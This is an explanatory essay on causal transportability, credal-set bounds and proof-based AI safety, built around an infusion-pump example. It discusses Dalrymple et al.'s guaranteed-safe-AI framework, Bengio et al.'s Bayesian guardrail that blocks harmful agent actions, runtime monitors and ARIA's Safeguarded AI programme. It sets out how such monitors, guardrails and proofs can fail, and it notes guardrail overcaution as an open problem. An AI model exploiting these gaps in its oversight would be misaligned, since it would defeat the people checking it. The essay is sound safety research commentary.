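Transportability theory studies when this further step is justified. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to apply causal effects learned in experiments to a new population in which only observation is possible. They add markers to a causal graph to show where the two populations may differ, and call the result a selection diagram. A marker pointing to a variable means that the variable may get its value differently in the two populations. Their procedures determine, before anyone has seen data, whether the effect in the new population can be calculated and which measurements are needed.

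If the pump's designers had recorded the second drug, their diagram would have had a marker pointing to drug use and none pointing to harm. The formula for the new population would then have been

P*(harm | do(high)) = Σ P(harm | do(high), z) P*(z)

where z is whether a patient takes the drug, and the star marks quantities in the new population. The harm rates within each group come from the trial, and the share of patients in each group comes from deployment. This gives the correct rate of 0.0607 before the pump has treated a single new patient.

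The data don't determine which formula to use when applying a trial's results to a new population. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three diagrams in which a recorded variable differs between the two populations, and each requires a different calculation. If the variable is age, researchers should weight the trial's result for each age by how common that age is in the new population. If it is only a sign of age, such as grey hair, and people go grey earlier in one population although the ages are the same, the trial's overall result applies unchanged. If it is an effect of the treatment, such as the level of a drug in the blood, researchers should weight the result for each level by how common that level is after treatment in the new population.

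Designers can mark a difference between the trial and deployment without knowing its cause. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) uses selection diagrams, which represent differences as unobserved factors that could produce them. The designers could therefore have drawn a marker pointing directly to harm, meaning that harm might depend on the setting differently in deployment for reasons they couldn't state. But then no formula could derive the deployment rate from the trial's rate, because harm could follow any rule in deployment. To get a number, they have to leave that marker out, which amounts to claiming that nothing else affecting harm has changed. A designer who had never thought of the second drug would probably have made this claim, and it would have been false.

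A weaker assumption is sometimes enough to transfer a treatment's effect from one population to another. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) considers the assumption that the effect depends on patients' recorded features in the same way in both populations, even if their outcomes without treatment differ. Researchers can then transfer the effect if they know how the new patients would do without the treatment. This still fails if the effect depends on a feature nobody recorded.

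A range may be transferable when the exact rate isn't. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the available data confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1 in every set of models that fits the diagram. Suppose the pump's trial had excluded everybody on the second drug, but the designers knew that 30% of patients in deployment take it. They would know that the harm rate is 0.001 for 70% of patients, but nothing about the rate for the rest. The overall rate would then be between 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007 and 0.0007 + 0.30 = 0.3007. The paper uses ranges of this kind to discard, before a bandit learner starts, any arm whose best case is worse than another arm's worst case. Its regret guarantee requires the transferred ranges to be correct. The pump's range is too wide to discard either setting, but the designers would at least learn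 from it that the high setting might be very dangerous.

### Causal models with credal sets

The bounds in these methods are also lower and upper expectations over credal sets. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) shows the exact connection. If the rules of a causal model are known but the probabilities of its hidden variables aren't, the data impose linear constraints on those probabilities, and the distributions that satisfy the constraints form a credal set. Existing algorithms for such sets can then compute the effects of interventions. They return a single number when the data determine the effect and an exact range otherwise.

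For the clinicians' records, the hidden variable can be a patient's type:

| Type of patient | Share |
|---|---|
| Received high, and it harmed them | 0.0015 |
| Received high, and it didn't | 0.4985 |
| Received low, and high would have harmed them | t |
| Received low, and high wouldn't have | 0.5 − t |

The records determine the first two shares but only the sum of the other two. The credal set contains one distribution for each t from 0 to 0.5. The harm rate under do(high) is 0.0015 + t, so it ranges from 0.0015 to 0.5015, which matches the worst-case bounds.

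Larger models have far more types, which makes the range difficult to compute. *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (2025) also works with the credal set of hidden-variable distributions that match the data. Zaffalon and Antonucci (2024) approximate the ranges and report how reliable the approximation is. They also point out a seemingly neglected limitation of the popular idea that researchers can bound counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in particular cases) without knowing the model's rules.

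*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) also accounts for the uncertainty that comes from a finite sample. It combines a confidence set, the distributions that the sample makes plausible, with the range due to hidden confounders. The distinction matters when deciding whether to collect more records, because they would shrink the confidence set but not the range due to hidden confounders, which remains even with infinite data.

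*Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Causal Inference under Credal Uncertainty* (Mai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies causal inference when the distribution behind the records is known only to lie in a credal set. Errors in the records can grow by a factor of up to 1 + 1/α when used to estimate an intervention's effect, where α is the lowest probability of treatment in any group. If clinicians gave the high setting to only 1% of some group, the factor could reach 101. Errors in such a group are also hard to detect, since few of its patients received the treatment. These results concern formulas that would give the exact effect if the distribution were known, so they don't cover cases where an unrecorded common cause makes such a formula wrong.

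*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) does allow for an unmeasured confounder. It uses the probability of treatment to limit how far the distribution of outcomes if everyone were treated can be from the distribution among people who were treated. If half of the patients received the high setting, their outcomes make up half of the outcomes under do(high). Each outcome's probability under do(high) is therefore at least half its probability among those patients, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69. Unlike Manski's bounds, this method also works for quantities with no fixed maximum, such as the length of a hospital stay.

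Not all of these sets come from data. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) chooses treatments by their worst case over a set of possible causal mechanisms, which should ideally include the plausible mechanisms and leave out irrelevant ones. Padh and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG Is Wrong and Here’s How to Deal with It*, compute bounds over a collection of plausible causal graphs, even when there are too many to list, so the bounds can allow for disagreement among researchers about the arrows. The collection still comes from prior knowledge, so it contains a graph with an arrow from the pump's setting to hearing loss only if somebody had a reason to include one.

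## What do safety proofs assume about the world outside their models?

Like causal graphs, the models behind safety proofs contain only what somebody had a reason to include. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems in critical settings should carry quantitative safety guarantees that meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone can't provide such guarantees, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions in use may differ from those in the test.

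The framework has three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. The pump's designers had a simple version of each part. Their world model contained two possible harm rates, their specification was a limit of 10 expected harmed patients in a thousand, and their proof was a line of arithmetic that anyone could check.

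The pump still wouldn't count as guaranteed safe, because the definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate them. A model over-approximates the world if it allows everything the world can do, and perhaps more. Anything true of every possibility in the model is then true of the world too. A range of harm rates from 0 to 0.2 at the high setting over-approximates the effects of the second drug. With that range, the verifier could prove only that the expected number harmed is at most 200 in a thousand, and the proof of a bound of 10 would correctly fail.

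The requirement therefore excludes, by definition, any relevant structure missing from the model. But the verifier checks only the model, not whether it matches the world, so a pump that violates the requirement can have the same proof as one that meets it.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully. The table also shows how the pump's second drug could enter each kind of model.

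| Level | World model | How the second drug could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Through the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Through the training data, where nobody could inspect it |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made models | Through the data, or through a published model used in the test |
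| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Through an expert who knows about the interaction |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Through data on what is in the patient's blood |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | It doesn't need to |

At Level 5, no missing cause can invalidate the proof, but few useful specifications hold in every possible world. For example, the designers might prove that the pump's software never issues a command above the high setting, but they couldn't prove that its commands harm nobody, because harm depends on the patient.

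Level 4 can still leave out the second drug, even though that drug obeys the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to humans also depends on facts about human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws. People have to infer such facts from observations, just as they have to infer the presence of a second drug.

One system can combine several levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, as partial models do. The model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

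Suppose nurses can switch the pump between its settings unpredictably. The designers could have the model allow the set of all possible sequences of settings. The worst sequence gives everybody the high setting, so the bound of 10 harmed patients still follows from the model however the nurses use the switch. But if nurses began giving the second drug alongside the infusion, the set wouldn't include that behaviour, because the model has no variable for the second drug.

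### Making assumptions explicit

One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Andrew Dickson made a version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that the best we can expect is guarantees about rough approximations of a system's physical behaviour, over short periods.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This conclusion seems premature, because an agent pursuing a goal needs to predict only what will help or hinder it, and can correct its course along the way. A safety proof also has to cover side effects that don't affect the goal. Even if an AI system contains an accurate model, it may be in a form that no human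 can audit.

Their more general defence is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. For example, the pump's model implies that only the setting affects harm, and a pharmacist who read it would probably object at once. If the same assumption were implicit in a trained network, the pharmacist would have no written statement of it to check.

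The advantage depends on the reader, who has to know about an interaction to notice that the model omits it. The defence gives a good reason to prefer written models to implicit ones, but it doesn't show that a written model is accurate enough for its proof to guarantee much about the real world.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that the model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. They illustrate this with a simple formula.

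### The probability that the model is wrong

Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, then we should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. So even with a flawless proof, a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step guarantees only about a 37% chance of success. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. The true probability of success may be higher than the formula gives, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a violation.

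The multiplication is valid only if the chance of an error stays at or below ε at every step, given that the model has been right so far. An average of one error per thousand steps isn't enough. If exactly one step in every thousand is wrong, the chance of 1,000 correct steps is zero. If the model is either right throughout or wrong throughout, that chance is 0.999.

Testing is one way to justify a value for ε. About 3,000 steps without an error would support ε = 0.001 with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 would support 0.00001. But this inference assumes that future steps resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize purely empirical safety claims for the same reason. A million safe miles suggest that a self-driving car has a low failure rate, but people may start driving more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them. A proof that relied on an ε estimated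 from tests would have the same weakness.

The testers also have to recognise errors when they occur. If each pump patient is a step, and the model is wrong about every patient who takes the second drug, then ε is 0.01 in the trial and 0.30 in deployment. Over ten patients, the formula gives 0.90 in the trial and 0.03 in deployment. The designers couldn't have calculated either figure, because their records don't show who takes the drug.

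They could instead look at the record of earlier pump models, as they could when choosing a prior for the catch-all. If one in ten of those models had omitted an important cause of harm, the guarantee would start at 0.9 before any other probabilities were multiplied in, and a better proof couldn't raise that starting point.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that uses many theories (hypotheses in the usual Bayesian sense) instead of a single world model with an error rate. Before each action, the guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

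They imagine a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions could be dangerous, because the correct member may be in a minority. But if the committee uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the guardrail also has to account for their posterior weights.

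When observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Let w be the weight of this cautious theory and h its predicted probability of harm, and let w* and h* be the same quantities for the true theory. By the way the guardrail chose, wh ≥ w\*h\*. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so w* ≥ w. It follows that

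w\*h ≥ wh ≥ w\*h\*

Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The division requires w* to be above zero. The proof doesn't determine how much data is enough.

Bengio and colleagues use a different argument for data whose distribution can change with the history. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior weight doesn't increase on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight never falls below δ times the prior weight. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01, its posterior weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.0005.

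The guardrail can therefore keep a shortlist. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist forever, and the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory is a valid bound on the true probability. In the example, α would have to be below 0.0005. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α is small enough.

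The pump's designers gave the true environment a prior probability of zero. After a typical trial of 10,000 patients, the posterior odds favour the 0.001 rate by about two billion to one. Unless α is below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, both versions of the guardrail then report a bound of 0.001, even though the trial rate is 0.00299. In deployment the true rate is 0.0607, but neither version can report a bound above 0.01, the highest rate in the class. The high setting stops being worthwhile at a rate of 0.02. If the hospital uses the guardrail to block that setting whenever the bound exceeds 0.02, the setting will never be blocked.

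When the true environment is not among the model's hypotheses and the posterior settles on the hypothesis closest to it in KL divergence, the guardrail can at best bound the harm that this hypothesis predicts.

Caution does help with theories that the designers have included but the data can't test. Suppose they include a theory under which the high setting harms few patients in the trial but many in deployment. The trial can't count against the theory's forecast for deployment, so the theory can stay on the shortlist and the guardrail can block the high setting. But the guardrail could also block that setting because of a false theory with the same forecast. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem.

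It also appeared in their experiment. An agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards for up to 25 rounds, and an episode ended in "death" if a reward exceeded a threshold. The 1,024 possible reward patterns were equally likely beforehand. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Even a guardrail that knew the true pattern allowed many deaths when it permitted a 10% risk per action, since taking that risk 25 times is fatal with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93. The true pattern was always among the 1,024, so the experiment didn't test a missing cause.

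Bengio and colleagues hope that theories covering only part of the world could remove the need for a prior on one complete and correct model. Infra-Bayesian learning has a similar aim, but it still requires a true partial model.

### Bugs in verified software

Software suits proofs because people wrote it and can read all of it. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that the ways to attack a program through its inputs are bounded and, in principle, fully describable. Its main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Systems that HACMS hardened with formal methods, including those on a helicopter, withstood intense attacks by expert testers.

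Other verified systems have failed because of bugs in parts that their proofs assumed were correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that each run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

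This is partly encouraging, because the proofs worked where they applied and the bugs clustered at identifiable boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The pump's designers have no such boundary to test, because nobody can list every way a drug's effects connect to the rest of a patient's life.

Even a proof about software can leave out a whole dimension of behaviour. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate from one another. According to ARIA, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. The proofs cover what programs can read and write, but the kernel's model leaves out how long operations take, just as the pump's model leaves out hearing loss. Two programs that share a processor's cache can therefore leak information, because one can infer what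 the other is doing from the speed of its own memory accesses.

David Cock and colleagues measured such leaks on seL4 in *The Last Mile* (2014) and found that defences that had worked very well on older processors were weaker on newer ones. The change in hardware was enough to weaken them, without any change to the kernel or its proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They propose extending the proofs down to processors, memory and sensors, with physics-based proofs for the simplest components. ARIA also wants to extend proofs to lower layers, since an attacker can still operate in any layer below the verified one. But its call excludes physical side channels, supply-chain attacks, misconfigured systems and the deception of staff. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on deception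 or the supply chain account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

### Checking the model while the system runs

If nobody can be sure that a model's assumptions hold, a monitor can check them during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shutting a system down when observations contradict its world model. Where a sudden stop would be dangerous, as with a moving car, they want a trustworthy backup to take over and bring the system to a safe state. The backup would only have to satisfy a more limited specification, and its proof would need weaker assumptions about the environment.

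Suppose the pump's monitor compares a harm rate of 0.05 with the model's highest rate, 0.01. The odds start even, and each harmed patient multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05 by five, while each unharmed patient multiplies them by about 0.96. The monitor switches the pump to the low setting when the odds reach 1,000 to one. If the true rate never exceeds 0.01, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitor runs. In deployment, the monitor switches the pump after about 130 patients on average, by which time the pump has harmed about eight of them.

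The monitor has to wait for harm because harm is the only variable it sees that the second drug affects. If the hospital also gave it patients' medication charts, it could compare how often patients take each drug with how often trial patients did. Only 1% of trial patients took the second drug, so the chance of finding three or more users among ten similar patients is about one in 9,000. In deployment, the third user arrives after ten patients on average, and the expected number harmed by then is about 0.6. A monitor that tracked hundreds of drugs would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but nobody would need to know beforehand which drug was dangerous.

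Somebody would still have to connect the charts to the monitor, because it can detect changes only in the variables it receives. Neither version would detect that the high setting was damaging patients' hearing.

The backup also depends on assumptions, since contaminated tubing could make the low setting harmful too. A backup helps most when the conditions that make the main model wrong don't also make the backup's model wrong, which is hard to check for a cause nobody has identified.

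Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 0.90 for 100 steps, compared with 0.37 for 1,000. But if each new proof uses the same model, the combined guarantee for ten 100-step periods is still 0.37. Renewing approval adds safety only if people learn something about the world between periods and correct the model.

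### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA has supported this line of research since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. Before it changed direction, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

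In 2025 ARIA invited bids for an £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, then cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required capabilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Existing cyber-physical projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could run to completion.

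ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it moved the programme to cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither source cites the difficulty of modelling the physical world, but the move postpones the hardest tests of world models, because a program's possible inputs are much easier to describe than a patient.

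The thesis allows for those harder cases. Its possible applications include medical-device controllers, and it calls for a modelling language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy leads one of the theory projects that ARIA funds. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter inviting applications, she writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

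Later in 2026, ARIA announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code on Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent red team that has been able to follow all the work spends a week trying to break it. ARIA says the attacks are necessary because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attack paths, and the assumptions beneath a proof may fail in deployment.
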